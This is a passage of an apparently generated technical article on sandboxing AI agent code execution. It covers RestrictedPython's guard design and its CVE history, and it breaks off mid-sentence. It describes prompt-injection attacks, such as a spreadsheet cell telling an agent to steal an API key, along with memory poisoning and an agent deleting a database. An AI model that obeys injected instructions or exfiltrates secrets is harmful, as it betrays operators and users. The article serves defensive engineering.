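# Sandboxing options for AI agent tool execution: RestrictedPython, subprocesses, Docker containers and serverless functions

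## What a tool call can do to the machine that runs it

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as answer. It can search files, query a database or run code the model has just written. Sandboxing means running such code in a confined environment to limit the harm that a mistake or an attack can do to the machine and the data around it. Developers commonly choose between a restricted interpreter inside the agent's own program, a separate process, a Docker container and a serverless function in a cloud. Each prevents only some kinds of harm, so comparing them requires knowing what unconfined code could do.

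### From the model's text to running code

A language model produces text. When a task needs an action, the model emits a *tool call*, a request that the surrounding program run a function or a piece of code and return the result. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps:

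1. The program sends the model a request, with a list of the tools available.
2. The model's reply contains a tool call.
3. The program executes code, using the arguments in that call.
4. The program sends the output back to the model in a second request.
5. The model replies with a final answer or with more tool calls.

Step 3 takes place on the *host*, the machine and operating system that run the agent's program. For most tools, this step carries little risk. A weather tool, for example, takes the name of a city and runs only code that a developer wrote. But a tool that runs code takes a program as its argument, so a developer can learn very little about what it will do by reviewing the tool's source.

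Suppose a data-analysis agent has a tool, `run_python`, that runs a string of Python code and returns whatever it prints. The machine running the agent stores sales records in `orders.csv` and an API key (in effect a password for an online service) in an environment variable. It can also connect to an internal database that outsiders cannot reach. A user asks which region sold the most last quarter, and the model makes a tool call with a few lines of Python that load the file and print its rows. In the simplest design, the agent's program runs this code in the same Python interpreter that runs the agent.

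The model wrote the code, and the operator's program ran it with all of that program's permissions, without anyone reading it first. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, thought this sounded risky in smolagents, a Hugging Face framework in which agents normally call tools by writing Python. He also explained that developers want this feature because one short program with a loop can replace many rounds of model output, each slow and costly.

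Some providers run the code themselves. Anthropic's code execution tool, for example, runs on Anthropic's servers. This moves the danger from the operator's host to the provider's servers, which the provider then has to protect.

### What the operating system controls

A *process* is a running instance of a program, with its own region of memory that other processes cannot normally read or write. The agent's program is one process, and in the simplest design the model's code runs inside it. Every process also belongs to a *user account*, which Linux records as a number. The kernel uses these numbers to determine which files a process may open, and a child process inherits them from its parent, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*.

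An *environment variable* is a name=value string that a process receives when it starts. Operators often store keys in environment variables to keep them out of source code. According to *environ(7)* in the Linux man-pages, a child process also inherits a copy of its parent's environment variables. If `run_python` is moved into a child process, that process therefore still receives the API key unless the developer removes it.

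The *kernel* is the core of the operating system and controls files, memory, processes and the network. A program requests access to these through a *system call*, which Ubuntu's *syscalls* manual page describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". Opening `orders.csv` and connecting to the database both require system calls. Reading a value already in the process's own memory does not, so the kernel cannot block it.

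A *virtual machine* is a computer imitated in software, with its own kernel. Programs inside it send their system calls to that kernel instead of the host's.

### How a spreadsheet cell becomes a program

Suppose a customer typed an instruction into the delivery notes field of an order form, and it is now in a cell of `orders.csv`. It says to read the API key and send it to an outside address. The first call to `run_python` prints the rows, and the agent's program returns the output, including the instruction, to the model. If the model follows the instruction, the second call contains code that steals the key. The user may still get the right answer about regions and not notice the theft.

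This is called *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a documented case very close to the running example. An attacker put an entire malicious instruction in a single spreadsheet cell. When a user asked a command-line assistant about one customer, the model gathered data from other rows and included it in its answer in encoded form. The terminal program that displayed the answer then sent the data out in a network lookup.

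Unlike ordinary software, which keeps code and data apart, an agent mixes instructions and retrieved data in its context with no enforced boundary between them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) identifies this as the root cause of injection attacks. An attacker can carry one out without access to the user's conversation by placing text in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will read, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

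Filtering the text beforehand is hard, partly because the same words can be harmless or hostile. Chang and colleagues give the example "Send the completed report to the address below." This sentence is content to report if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. They also describe a case where Claude rejected a plainly destructive command but carried out a disguised version of it.

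The survey cites tests by Maloyan and colleagues in which such attacks had success rates of 50 to 80% against commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 adversarial tasks against agents that work permanently inside a user's environment with access to files and credentials. Between 20% and 70% of the attacks succeeded across 15 pairings of platform and model. The attacks included malicious add-ons and tampered memory as well as injected documents, so this range does not measure prompt injection alone.

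A low score on a benchmark would not establish how vulnerable a particular agent is to attack. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and found that most concentrate on one kind of attack, in which the instruction is visible, plainly worded and delivered in one piece.

Code that a model writes for `run_python` after reading outside text is *untrusted code*, meaning that the operator cannot vouch for its author or content. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* reaches the same conclusion after the company's security testers found a serious flaw in a data-analysis library of this kind. NVIDIA recommends filtering as an extra layer but holds that only isolating the running code can contain an attack.

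### Eight attacks

Eight kinds of harm cover what hostile code in `run_python` might attempt.

1. *Runaway use of processor, memory or processes.* The code loops forever, fills the memory or keeps starting new processes until the host stalls and other users lose service.
2. *Reading or changing the agent program's own memory.* That memory may hold the conversation, other users' data and the functions that carry out tool calls. Code that can write to it could, for instance, replace the function that asks a human for approval.
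3. *Reading secrets in host files or environment variables.* The API key is the obvious target. Configuration files and saved logins are others.
4. *Changing or deleting host files.* The code overwrites `orders.csv`, or edits the agent's own source code so that the next start runs something else.
5. *Sending data out or reaching internal services.* Here the host serves as a stepping stone. The attacker cannot reach the internal database from outside, but code on the host can.
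6. *Leaving something behind for a later call or another user.* This might be an altered file, a process that keeps running or a false entry in the agent's long-term memory.
7. *Attacking the kernel or the isolation software.* The code exploits a flaw in whatever enforces the sandbox, and success usually reopens several of the other attacks.
8. *Misusing what the tool was legitimately given.* If the analysis needs a database login, hostile code can copy the customer table over a connection that every rule permits.

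The theft in the running example consists of attack 3 followed by attack 5, so preventing either one blocks the direct route. If only network access is blocked, the key can still get out indirectly. The code can print the key, the agent's program returns the output to the model, and the model can then include the key in the arguments of another tool or in its answer. The spreadsheet case worked in much this way, since the model's answer contained the data and the terminal sent it.

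Deleting the sandbox may not undo attack 6. Chang and colleagues describe an injected document about Albert Einstein that led Microsoft's Copilot assistant to store a malicious instruction in its memory, where it affected later conversations. Niu and colleagues found that the agents they studied reload memory and configuration files at every start without checking whether anyone has tampered with them. If that memory is stored outside the sandbox, using a fresh sandbox for each call doesn't remove the malicious instruction.

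Attacks 1 and 4 can happen without an attacker. A model can mistakenly write a loop that never ends, or a clean-up command that points at the wrong folder. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats containing unintended side effects as a basic purpose of sandboxing. It also warns of a related failure one level up, where the agent's own loop repeats tool calls endlessly and runs up costs. A time limit on `run_python` applies to each call separately, so an agent can still make thousands of calls that each finish in time. The agent's program therefore needs its own limit on steps and spending.

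Red Hat mentions an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds, with no way to recover it. Red Hat names neither the company nor the cause, and it is promoting a sandboxing product, so the story only illustrates how much damage is possible. Still, the difference between accident and attack matters when choosing a sandbox, because code that does damage by mistake isn't designed to get around limits, and a fairly simple barrier will usually contain it.

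### Three strengths of guarantee

Two sandboxes can have the same rule, such as "no access to host files", but differ greatly in how hard that rule is to break, depending largely on what enforces it.

Rules checked by software in the same process give the weakest guarantee, because the checker and the untrusted code share an interpreter and memory. The rules hold only if the checker blocks every path to a forbidden function, and a single missed path may give the code everything the agent has.

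Rules enforced by the kernel are stronger. Code in an ordinary process cannot alter the kernel's memory and must request files or connections through system calls, which the kernel can refuse. An attacker needs a kernel flaw to get past a correctly configured rule. Such flaws turn up, since Linux has several hundred system calls, and every process on the host relies on the same kernel.

A virtual machine gives the code its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls only the virtual machine and must still break through the software that separates it from the host.

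The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public scoring scheme from March 2026, draws similar lines. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes its scale of zero to four. Zero means no enforcement, and one means a convention that the code can ignore. Two means software enforcement that the code cannot bypass from inside but an operator could reconfigure. Three means irreversible enforcement by the kernel. Four means "structural" protection, where the protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox. Most of the scores published so far are based on product documentation rather than hands-on tests, so the scale is more useful than the rankings.

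The top score also reflects what the sandbox gives the code access to, which the three strengths leave out. If a virtual machine has the API key in its environment and an open route to the internet, the theft in the running example would succeed without any *escape*, meaning that the code would not gain any access the sandbox was meant to deny. A key that nobody put into the sandbox is safe from attack 3 there, even if the barrier is modest.

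### The four tiers

The four options, or *tiers*, use these guarantees in different ways. RestrictedPython is a library that checks and rewrites Python code before the agent's own process runs it. The subprocess tier runs the code for each call in a new process, whose memory the kernel keeps separate from the agent's. A Docker container for each execution uses further features of the host's kernel to give the code its own view of files, processes and network. With a serverless function, a cloud provider runs the code on its own machines, often inside a small virtual machine.

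All four options confine only the code from `run_python`. Red Hat considers this a reasonable starting point but warns that the agent process, with its credentials, remains exposed. If the injected instruction leads the model to misuse an email tool instead of writing Python, the sandbox offers no protection.

The tiers are also not strictly ranked. A plain subprocess runs under the agent's user account and can open any file that account can, whereas RestrictedPython can withhold the function for opening files.

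## RestrictedPython: checking and rewriting code before it runs

With RestrictedPython, `run_python` stays inside the agent's own process. The library rejects some of the model's code and rewrites the rest, which the agent's interpreter then runs. The kernel adds no further restrictions, so this tier offers only the weakest of the three guarantees.

### From website scripts to agents

RestrictedPython comes from Zope, a web application server written in Python, and is also a core part of Plone, a content management system built on Zope. Users of Zope and Plone sites can write short scripts in the browser, or "through the web" as Zope's developers call it, for example to check form input. According to RestrictedPython's documentation, web framework developers wanted to let users extend a site this way, but giving them a Python interface is a potential security risk.

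Plone applies the restrictions to scripts and page templates that people edit in the browser, while add-on code installed on the server runs as ordinary Python, according to Plone's *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython*. The people editing in the browser are usually trusted too. An entry in GitLab's advisory database calls a site that lets untrusted users write such scripts "a non-default configuration and likely to be extremely rare". *About RestrictedPython*, a guide for the Plone add-on Ambidexterity, describes the library as a safety net and tells administrators not to give scripting rights to untrusted or careless users. In an agent, however, `run_python` receives untrusted code whenever the model has read outside text.

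RestrictedPython's maintainers offer it as a tool for defining a trusted environment in which untrusted code can run. The application has to build that environment. On the front page of their documentation, the maintainers write that RestrictedPython itself is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment".

### How the library processes a program

Python normally runs a string of code in two stages. The function `compile` turns the text into byte code, the compact instructions that the interpreter executes, and `exec` runs them. RestrictedPython replaces `compile` with its own function, `compile_restricted`, and leaves `exec` as it is. The full sequence has five steps:

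1. *Parse.* Python's parser turns the text into a syntax tree, a data structure in which every loop, assignment and function call is a node.
2. *Refuse.* A policy visits each node. If it finds a forbidden construct or name, it records an error with the line number and the library produces no byte code.
3. *Rewrite.* The policy replaces certain operations, such as reading an attribute, with calls to guard functions.
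4. *Compile.* Python's own `compile` turns the altered tree into ordinary byte code.
5. *Run.* The application passes the byte code to `exec`, with a dictionary of the names that the code may use.

The policy uses an allowlist for syntax. It has a method for each kind of node it permits and blocks all others, according to RestrictedPython's *API overview*. The library therefore rejects new Python language features until a maintainer writes methods for them. The policy also forbids "star imports", which bring in every name from a module.

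RestrictedPython rejects names that begin with an underscore, except a bare `_`. Python uses such names for many internal attributes, such as `__traceback__`, which leads from an error to a record of the functions that were running when it occurred. A harmless-looking object can have attributes that lead, over several steps, to things the application never meant to share. *Untrusted interpreters*, the guide to untrustedpython, a Zope package built on RestrictedPython, gives this as its reason for controlling every attribute read. The guards' own names also begin with an underscore, so the same rule is meant to stop the code from defining a false `_getattr_` and switching off the check.

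Some attributes that expose Python's internals don't start with an underscore. The library keeps a list of these, and RestrictedPython's *Contributing* tells maintainers to review it by hand for every new version of Python. This is weaker than the protection for syntax, because one of these attributes gets through if nobody has listed it.

RestrictedPython also depends closely on the Python interpreter. It supports only CPython, the standard implementation, and according to its changelog, it can be used with Python 3.15 but nobody has yet done a security audit for that version.

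### A three-line program before and after

Suppose the agent's program has opened `orders.csv` itself and gives the model's code two objects, a list called `rows` and an empty dictionary called `totals`. To find out which region sold the most, the model writes:

```python
for row in rows:
    totals[row["region"]] = totals.get(row["region"], 0) + row["amount"]
print(totals)
```

After rewriting, the program looks roughly like this:

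```python
_print = _print_(_getattr_)
for row in _getiter_(rows):
    _write_(totals)[_getitem_(row, "region")] = (
        _getattr_(totals, "get")(_getitem_(row, "region"), 0)
        + _getitem_(row, "amount"))
_print._call_print(totals)
```

The result is the same, but the program now calls five guards along the way:

- `_getattr_` receives an object and the name of an attribute, here `get`. It returns the attribute or raises an error.
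- `_getitem_` does the same for an item in a list or dictionary, here the region or the amount in a row.
- `_write_` receives an object that the code is about to change. It returns the object if the change is allowed and otherwise raises an error.
- `_getiter_` receives whatever the code wants to loop over and returns something that it may loop over.
- `_print_` creates a collector for printed text.

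The printed text goes to the collector instead of the screen. Restricted code can read it through a special variable, `printed`, so the developer of `run_python` might add a final line such as `result = printed` to get the output back to the model.

The guards run during execution, so they can check values that the policy cannot check from the source text alone. For example, Python's `getattr` function takes an attribute name as a string, which a program can build at runtime. An application that offers `getattr` therefore has to supply a guarded version.

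### What the library supplies and what the application must add

RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* states that the library "only provides the raw material for restricted execution". This material includes three reduced sets of Python's built-in functions. `safe_builtins` contains basic functions but leaves out dangerous ones such as `open`. `limited_builtins` has restricted versions of `range`, `list` and `tuple`, and `utility_builtins` gives access to the `math`, `random` and `string` modules and to sets.

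RestrictedPython also provides some ready-made guards. `safer_getattr` blocks access to attributes whose names begin with an underscore and to the `format` method of strings, which the maintainers consider harmful. According to the documentation, `full_write_guard` lets the code change dictionaries and lists but very little else. The program above would pass it, since `totals` is a dictionary.

The application has to assemble these pieces into the dictionary that it passes to `exec`. If it leaves out a guard that the code needs, the program simply stops with an error. Other mistakes are harder to notice:

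- *Running the byte code without the dictionary.* RestrictedPython's *Basic usage* warns that code from `compile_restricted` still runs against the full set of library modules and functions unless the application limits them.
- *Supplying a guard that checks nothing.* The documentation's own example of printing sets `_getattr_` to Python's ordinary `getattr`. That is enough to demonstrate printing, but a developer who copies it has no check on attributes at run time. The maintainers themselves call the library's default for `_getiter_` "unguarded".
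- *Switching the policy off.* Setting `policy=None` removes the restrictions altogether. RestrictedPython's *Usage in frameworks and Zope* explains that this setting was a help in moving Zope packages to Python 3.

The reduced built-ins also leave out too much for a lot of everyday code. *safepython*, a module for running code written by models, merges all three sets of them but still has to add core types such as `dict`, `list` and `set`.

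The hardest decision is which objects to pass in. RestrictedPython rewrites only the code submitted to it, and any function that the application supplies runs as ordinary Python with all of the agent's permissions. For example, if a helper called `load_table` accepts any path and returns the file's rows, the model's code can use it to read every file that the agent can read, because no guard checks what happens inside the helper.

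Zope's untrustedpython package addresses this problem by wrapping every outside object in a proxy that checks the user's permission for each operation, then wraps the result in a proxy too. Only simple values such as strings and numbers are exempt. Ambidexterity's scripts show why such extensive checking is needed. They receive an object called `context`, through which a knowledgeable programmer with the right permissions can reach nearly everything in the site's database. Zope checks permissions along the way, which prevents an ordinary contributor from doing the same.

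RestrictedPython on its own has no user accounts or permissions to check. An agent developer who uses it must either write an equivalent permission system or pass in only plain data, as in the example with `rows` and `totals`.

### The running example under RestrictedPython

Suppose the developer has carefully set this up so that the code gets `safe_builtins`, working guards and the two plain objects, and cannot import modules. The instruction in the delivery notes still reaches the model, which may write code to steal the API key.

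That code would normally start with `import os` to read an environment variable, but the library's README shows this line failing with "ImportError: \_\_import\_\_ not found". The code can't open a configuration file either, because the name `open` does not exist in this environment. Connecting to the internal database or an outside address would require another import. Reading secrets (attack 3), changing host files (attack 4) and sending data out (attack 5) therefore all fail. The code also can't leak a key through the model's answer, because it never obtains one to print.

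The agent's own memory (attack 2) has the same protection, because the code can reach only the objects it has been given and whatever the guards let it reach from there. The code also cannot directly make the system calls that an attack on the kernel (attack 7) would need. If the application builds a new dictionary for each call, a later call will find little left from earlier ones (attack 6), although changes to a shared object would persist. The code can still print every customer record in `rows`, because it was legitimately given that data (attack 8).

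All of this depends on the guards, because the API key is still in the agent's process. The vulnerability register GCVE added an entry for a sandbox escape to its *Restrictedpython* listing in October 2026. The maintainers recommend additional measures to protect the application and the server. Running the whole agent in a container would be one such measure.

RestrictedPython doesn't prevent runaway resource use (attack 1), even when every guard works. An infinite `while` loop is valid restricted code, so it runs and never returns control to the agent's program. Code that keeps adding to a list uses up the agent's own memory, and if the operating system then kills the process, every conversation in it stops. The restricted `range` in `limited_builtins` makes some of these attacks harder, but neither example needs `range`.

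RestrictedPython sets no limit on time or memory. The untrustedpython guide leaves these limits to whoever builds the interpreter, which "may or may not provide protection against excessive resource usage". Ambidexterity's guide warns that a script waiting on a slow network request blocks one of the server threads that answer visitors, and that a few such scripts can take a Plone site down for a while. An endless loop would similarly disrupt an agent that serves many users. Stopping it reliably requires running the code in a separate process, which the agent's program can kill from outside.

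### The cost to usefulness

A model asked to analyse sales data will usually try to use pandas, the most widely used Python library for working with tables. In the careful setup above, `import pandas` fails. The developer could permit it, but pandas has public methods that read files, write files and fetch data from web addresses. RestrictedPython wouldn't block these methods, because their names don't start with an underscore and it doesn't rewrite the library's own code. Allowing pandas without further checks would make attacks 3, 4 and 5 possible again through the library's ordinary functions.

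Ambidexterity avoids this by letting scripts import only `math`, `random`, `string`, `datetime` and `re`, because its developers "can't vet the whole Python or Zope/Plone libraries for safety". These modules are probably enough to validate a web form, but they are a poor substitute for pandas for data analysis.

A developer can also approve a library one method at a time, as in *safepyrun*, a tool for running models' code that was built on RestrictedPython. The developer registers `mean` and `reshape` to let a model average and reshape numerical arrays, and can limit which folders a method that saves a table to disk may write to. This keeps the restrictions meaningful, but someone has to judge every method, and the model's code fails whenever it uses an unregistered one.

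According to the tool's documentation, RestrictedPython will not stop a determined adversary, but this matters little because a language model is a well-meaning but sometimes clumsy collaborator. That argument is reasonable for accidents, such as a clean-up command pointed at the wrong folder. It is much weaker once the model has read delivery notes from a stranger, who may well be a determined adversary. The tool's defaults reflected the assumption of a well-meaning model by letting code read any file and make web requests, so hostile code could have read a saved login and sent it out without escaping the sandbox.

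*safepyrun 0.2.11* (Howard, 2026) no longer lists RestrictedPython among its dependencies. It relies instead on audit events, which CPython raises before operations such as writing a file, starting a process or opening a network connection. The tool blocks these operations unless they occur inside a function the developer has approved. Because it checks the code's effects, most pandas calculations can run without anyone registering each method. Network access is now off by default, but the code can still read files, and Howard repeats the warning about determined adversaries.

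Developers of other data-analysis tools have run into the same problem with their own allowlists, which do not use RestrictedPython. PandasAI permits seven modules, including pandas, and warns that adding a custom library makes arbitrary code execution possible. Vizro combines a list of permitted packages with a list of methods considered unsafe. Its developers caution that such safeguards "can never be 100% effective" and advise running the system in an isolated environment. PandasAI now offers such an environment, a Docker container that runs offline. Plone has long experience with restricted scripts, and its documentation says that "RestrictedPython was bad idea and mostly causes headache."

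## The record of flaws in restricted Python interpreters

A careful RestrictedPython setup protects the API key only if its guards cover every path to it. Since July 2023, the library's maintainers have repeatedly closed paths that the guards did not cover. Other Python filters, including several in agent software, have had very similar flaws.

### Six flaws in RestrictedPython

GCVE's RestrictedPython listing has six entries, none later than September 2026. Each has a CVE identifier from the public register of software flaws. The severity scale runs from 0 to 10, where 7.0 and above is high and 9.0 and above is critical.

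| CVE | Published | Class of flaw | Severity | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37271 | 11 July 2023 | Escape through unchecked stack frames | 8.4 high or 9.9 critical | 5.3 and 6.1 |
| CVE-2023-41039 | 30 August 2023 | Disclosure of data through string formatting | 8.3 high | 5.4 and 6.2 |
| CVE-2024-47532 | 30 September 2024 | Information leak through error objects and the `string` module | 6.5 medium or 8.7 high | 7.3 |
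| CVE-2025-22153 | 23 January 2025 | Bypass through an interpreter bug reached by `try/except*` | 7.9 high | 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-55830 | 8 July 2026 | Guards shadowed by parameter names | 8.3 high | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-76825 | 16 September 2026 | Escape through `string.Formatter` | 8.4 high | 8.4 |

Two of the flaws have two scores each. For the first, *CVE-2023-37271 (GCVE-0-2023-37271)* (2023), from Luxembourg's computer incident centre CIRCL, lists 8.4 from GitHub, which considered the attack complex, and 9.9 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which considered it simple. For the 2024 leak, *CVE-2024-47532* (2024), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists 6.5 under version 3 of the scoring system and 8.7 under version 4.

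The table probably understates the number of flaws. RestrictedPython's changelog for version 7.2 (August 2024) lists a fix for "a potential breakout capability" in the `safer_getattr` guard but gives no CVE.

Three of the six flaws depend partly on what the application exposes. CVE-2026-76825 affects only applications that let restricted code reach Python's standard `string` module or its `Formatter` class. Operators could avoid the 2024 leak by withholding the `string` module, which the library's own `utility_builtins` supplied. CVE-2026-55830 is a bypass in the library itself, but how much an attacker gains from it depends on the application. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026), the attacker can run arbitrary code if the application also handles objects from the sandbox unsafely.

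Exposure to the other three flaws depended little on the application developer's choices. The stack-frame flaw put at risk every installation that let untrusted users write restricted code, according to NVD's *CVE-2023-37271 Detail*. The 2023 formatting flaw affected all known versions and had no workaround. Exposure to the `try/except*` flaw depended on the Python version in use.

The `run_python` setup described above doesn't give the model's code the `string` module or let it import one, so CVE-2026-76825 would not affect it. The stack-frame flaw would have affected it before July 2023, because that flaw required only ordinary language features that the library allowed.

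### Every object leads to others

Nearly everything in a Python program is an object, and objects hold references to other objects. A function refers to the global names of the module that defined it, and an error refers to its traceback, the record of running functions. Each entry is a *stack frame*, which holds one function's variables and refers to the caller's frame.

The agent's program and the model's code share an interpreter, so references connect all their objects, including the API key. If the guards fail to block even one of these references, the model's code may be able to reach the key.

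CVE-2023-37271 was a link of this kind. RestrictedPython allowed generators, which produce values one at a time and give access to their own stack frames. The library did not check access to frames, so hostile code could follow them from the restricted program into the application that had called it. The attributes involved don't begin with an underscore, so the maintainers fixed the flaw by forbidding them by name.

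The 2024 leak used a different link, the `AttributeError` that Python raises when code tries to access an attribute an object doesn't have. The error carries a reference to that object, so a seemingly harmless error could expose data that the guards were supposed to protect.

A restricted interpreter can rarely remove the dangerous objects altogether, because Python depends on them. *PEP 578*, a design document for the Python language (Dower, 2018), gives the example of compiling text into byte code. Without this ability, Python cannot import modules from source code, but if any part of it remains, there are "too many ways" to reach it indirectly.

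### Lookups that the guards never see

RestrictedPython rewrites only the submitted code, so it does not check attributes that library functions look up on that code's behalf. Much of the standard library is written in C and has no Python source to rewrite.

A Python format string is a template with slots for values, and a slot can also refer to an attribute of a value or an item inside it. The policy doesn't check these references because they are text inside a string, and Python's formatter does the lookup itself. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-41039 Detail*, whoever controls the format string can therefore read every object reachable from those the code already has.

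Three years later, another flaw, CVE-2026-76825, was found in the same feature. `string.Formatter`, a class for building custom formatters, is written in Python, but RestrictedPython never rewrites it. Its methods can return the objects they find as well as text. Restricted code could use those objects to open files or run code on the host, which is more serious than the 2023 disclosure.

The developers of other filters overlooked formatting too:

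- *AccessControl*, the package behind Zope's permission checks, had a safe replacement for one formatting method and blocked `string.Formatter`, but it left a closely related method unsafe, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2075*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages.
- *Jinja*, a template engine for web pages, has a sandbox that catches direct calls to the formatting method. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1475* describes how an indirect call got past it and allowed arbitrary Python code to run.
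- *asteval*, a library for evaluating Python expressions, had a flaw in its handling of format strings with the same result, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026) scores at 8.4.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61774 · Pypi · Praisonaiagents* (2026) reports a similar gap in the filter that the agent framework PraisonAI runs inside a subprocess. These projects check code in different ways, so it is hard to attribute the repeated failures to one team's carelessness. Each project had to anticipate every library function that performs lookups, but missed at least one way to perform them through formatting.

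### New syntax in every release

Python's developers add features every year, and the maintainers of a filter have to work out what each one lets hostile code do. RestrictedPython allows only the syntax on an approved list, so its maintainers can create a security hole by approving a feature they have misjudged.

Python 3.11 introduced `except*`, which handles several errors at once. RestrictedPython's maintainers allowed it in version 6.0, in November 2022. CPython had a *type confusion* bug in this feature, in which it treated an object in memory as if it were of another type. Hostile code could use the bug to bypass RestrictedPython. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026), the maintainers argue that the bug should be fixed in Python itself. They still removed support for `except*` in version 8.0, noting that restricted code probably had no use for it. Versions before 6.0 were safe because they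 had never accepted the syntax. Debian's *CVE-2025-22153* lists two releases of the Linux distribution as unaffected for this reason.

No guard can catch a bug of this sort, because guards are Python functions that rely on the interpreter to behave correctly. Jon Ribbens, who challenged Python's developers to break a restricted mode he had written, accepted this point in an exchange quoted by Turner (2016) in *Challenge*. Others had reminded him that CPython's source code includes a collection of programs known to crash it.

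CVE-2026-55830 came from a smaller addition, the positional-only parameters introduced in Python 3.8 in 2019, which a caller must fill by position instead of by name. RestrictedPython bans names such as `_getattr_` to keep code from replacing a guard. It already applied this ban to other parameters, but did not extend it to positional-only ones until June 2026. Its default refusal of unknown syntax did not catch them because Python's syntax tree stores them in a new field of a node that the policy had already approved, rather than in a new node.

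An audit can also miss a change that doesn't affect syntax. According to the changelog for version 5.2, from November 2021, a review of Python 3.10's changes found nothing that required action. But Python 3.10 had added a reference from an `AttributeError` to the object concerned, which led to a CVE almost three years later.

The maintainers have often been cautious. In 2019 they allowed `...`, a symbol that does almost nothing in Python, then banned it four months later because its security implications were not completely clear. They did not allow it again until May 2026.

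### The same pattern in agent software

Developers of agent software have written filters of their own, usually without RestrictedPython, and the public register has entries for several of them.

The smolagents framework has a local executor that reads the syntax tree of the model's code and carries out each operation inside the agent's process. In CVE-2025-5120, hostile code could use permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. CVE-2025-9959 concerned incomplete checks on attributes whose names begin and end with double underscores. According to its entry, an attacker would need prompt injection to get the model to write the hostile code, so the threat is the same as in the delivery notes example.

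CVE-2026-0863 affected the Python runner in n8n, a workflow automation tool. An attacker could combine string formatting with error handling to run unrestricted Python. RestrictedPython has had weaknesses in both areas. In n8n's internal mode, the attacker could take over the whole installation, but external mode ran the code in a separate container, which reduced the impact considerably.

Langroid, another agent framework, has its own entry, CVE-2026-54769. In PandasAI, prompt injection could make the library run arbitrary Python code instead of answering a question about data (CVE-2024-12366). PandasAI now offers an optional Docker sandbox, but by default the code runs without it and is not isolated from the operating system.

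### What Python's developers advise

Python once had two official modules, `rexec` and `Bastion`, that let a trusted program run untrusted code in what Python's *Restricted Execution* calls a "padded cell", with limited access to the rest of the system. Python's developers disabled both in version 2.3 because of security holes they could not readily fix, and removed `rexec` in Python 3.0.

*Security and the rexec module* (Germano, 2003) quotes an official guide to `rexec`, withdrawn at the time. According to the guide, the module went wrong because nobody had ever audited it exhaustively or updated it for "new-style classes", a redesign of Python's type system. RestrictedPython's maintainers face the same auditing and updating with every release.

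Victor Stinner, a core Python developer, tried again with pysandbox, which he hoped to add to CPython once it was safe and stable. After three years of work, Stinner (2013) told his colleagues in *The pysandbox project is broken* that he now considered it "broken by design". He added that others had warned him earlier, but he had needed to experience it himself. Guido van Rossum (2013), Python's creator, called the announcement courageous and wrote that "negative results are also results".

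In the same discussion, Nick Coghlan (2013) wrote that the only sandboxes he even remotely trusted were those built into the operating system. He considered even Lua, a much smaller language than Python, hard to secure within a process.

Dower (2017), in *PEP 551*, turned this experience into a rule: "Do not attempt to implement a sandbox within the Python runtime." He recommends either running ordinary Python in an environment with "at least hypervisor-level isolation", which means a virtual machine, or preventing unauthorised code from starting. He also advises against relying on static analysis (inspecting code before it runs) to decide whether untrusted code is safe.

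PEP 551 is not official policy because its author withdrew it, and a note now directs readers to consult their own security experts. His standard is also stricter than Coghlan's, since it would rule out an ordinary container. But PEP 578, which was accepted, also states that every earlier attempt to sandbox CPython failed.

PEP 578 introduced the audit events that safepyrun now relies on. They were designed mainly for logging. Dower acknowledges that they can block an operation and so provide "some level of sandboxing", but warns that blocking attackers early tends to push them towards methods that are harder to detect.

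### What a filter is still good for

Defenders of restricted interpreters can accept this history and still see a use for them. *Challenge* (Stinner, 2010) quotes a participant in a 2010 discussion who guessed that Google must put any Python sandbox inside a stronger barrier. On this view, users mostly learn from the Python layer what they may do, and the operating system provides the real security.

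This argument works well for accidents, since a model trying to add up sales by region is very unlikely to climb through stack frames by mistake. The filter also gives an immediate error with a reason, which the model can use to correct its code.

A filter also makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to get the model to write code that exploits a particular flaw in a particular version, rather than just asking for the API key in an injected instruction. In a November 2024 assessment shown on CIRCL's page, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the stack-frame flaw but rated its technical impact as total. GitHub and NVD disagree on how much effort such an attack takes. Once an advisory is public, attackers can reuse someone else's work against any operator who hasn't upgraded.

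The published severity scores may also be too low for agents. The scores for CVE-2025-22153 and CVE-2026-55830 assume that an attacker already has high privileges. That assumption fits a typical Zope site, but the stranger who wrote the delivery notes needs no account on the agent's system.

A filter is therefore worth having as a second layer, but is a poor choice as the only barrier between untrusted code and a valuable secret.

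### Interpreters that share no objects with the host

Some designs avoid the problem by running the untrusted code in a separate interpreter that contains none of the agent's objects. These designs do not need to guard each attribute, because the code can follow references only to other parts of the sandbox.

PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, had an early version of this idea. In *Add a frozendict builtin type*, a mailing-list discussion, Stinner describes how PyPy's sandbox runs code in a process without privileges and redirects every system call to a second process, which checks it. Stinner objected that a policy for system calls is very hard to write. Coghlan (2014) replied in *Reviving restricted mode?* that the sandbox denies all direct system access by default, so a developer adds only the access the code needs.

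A more recent option is to compile the Python interpreter to *WebAssembly*, a low-level instruction format originally designed for web browsers. A program called a runtime executes these instructions. It gives the interpreter its own block of memory and prevents it from reading or writing memory outside that block. The interpreter can't make system calls directly and can only call functions that the surrounding program supplies.

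For `run_python`, the sequence would be as follows:

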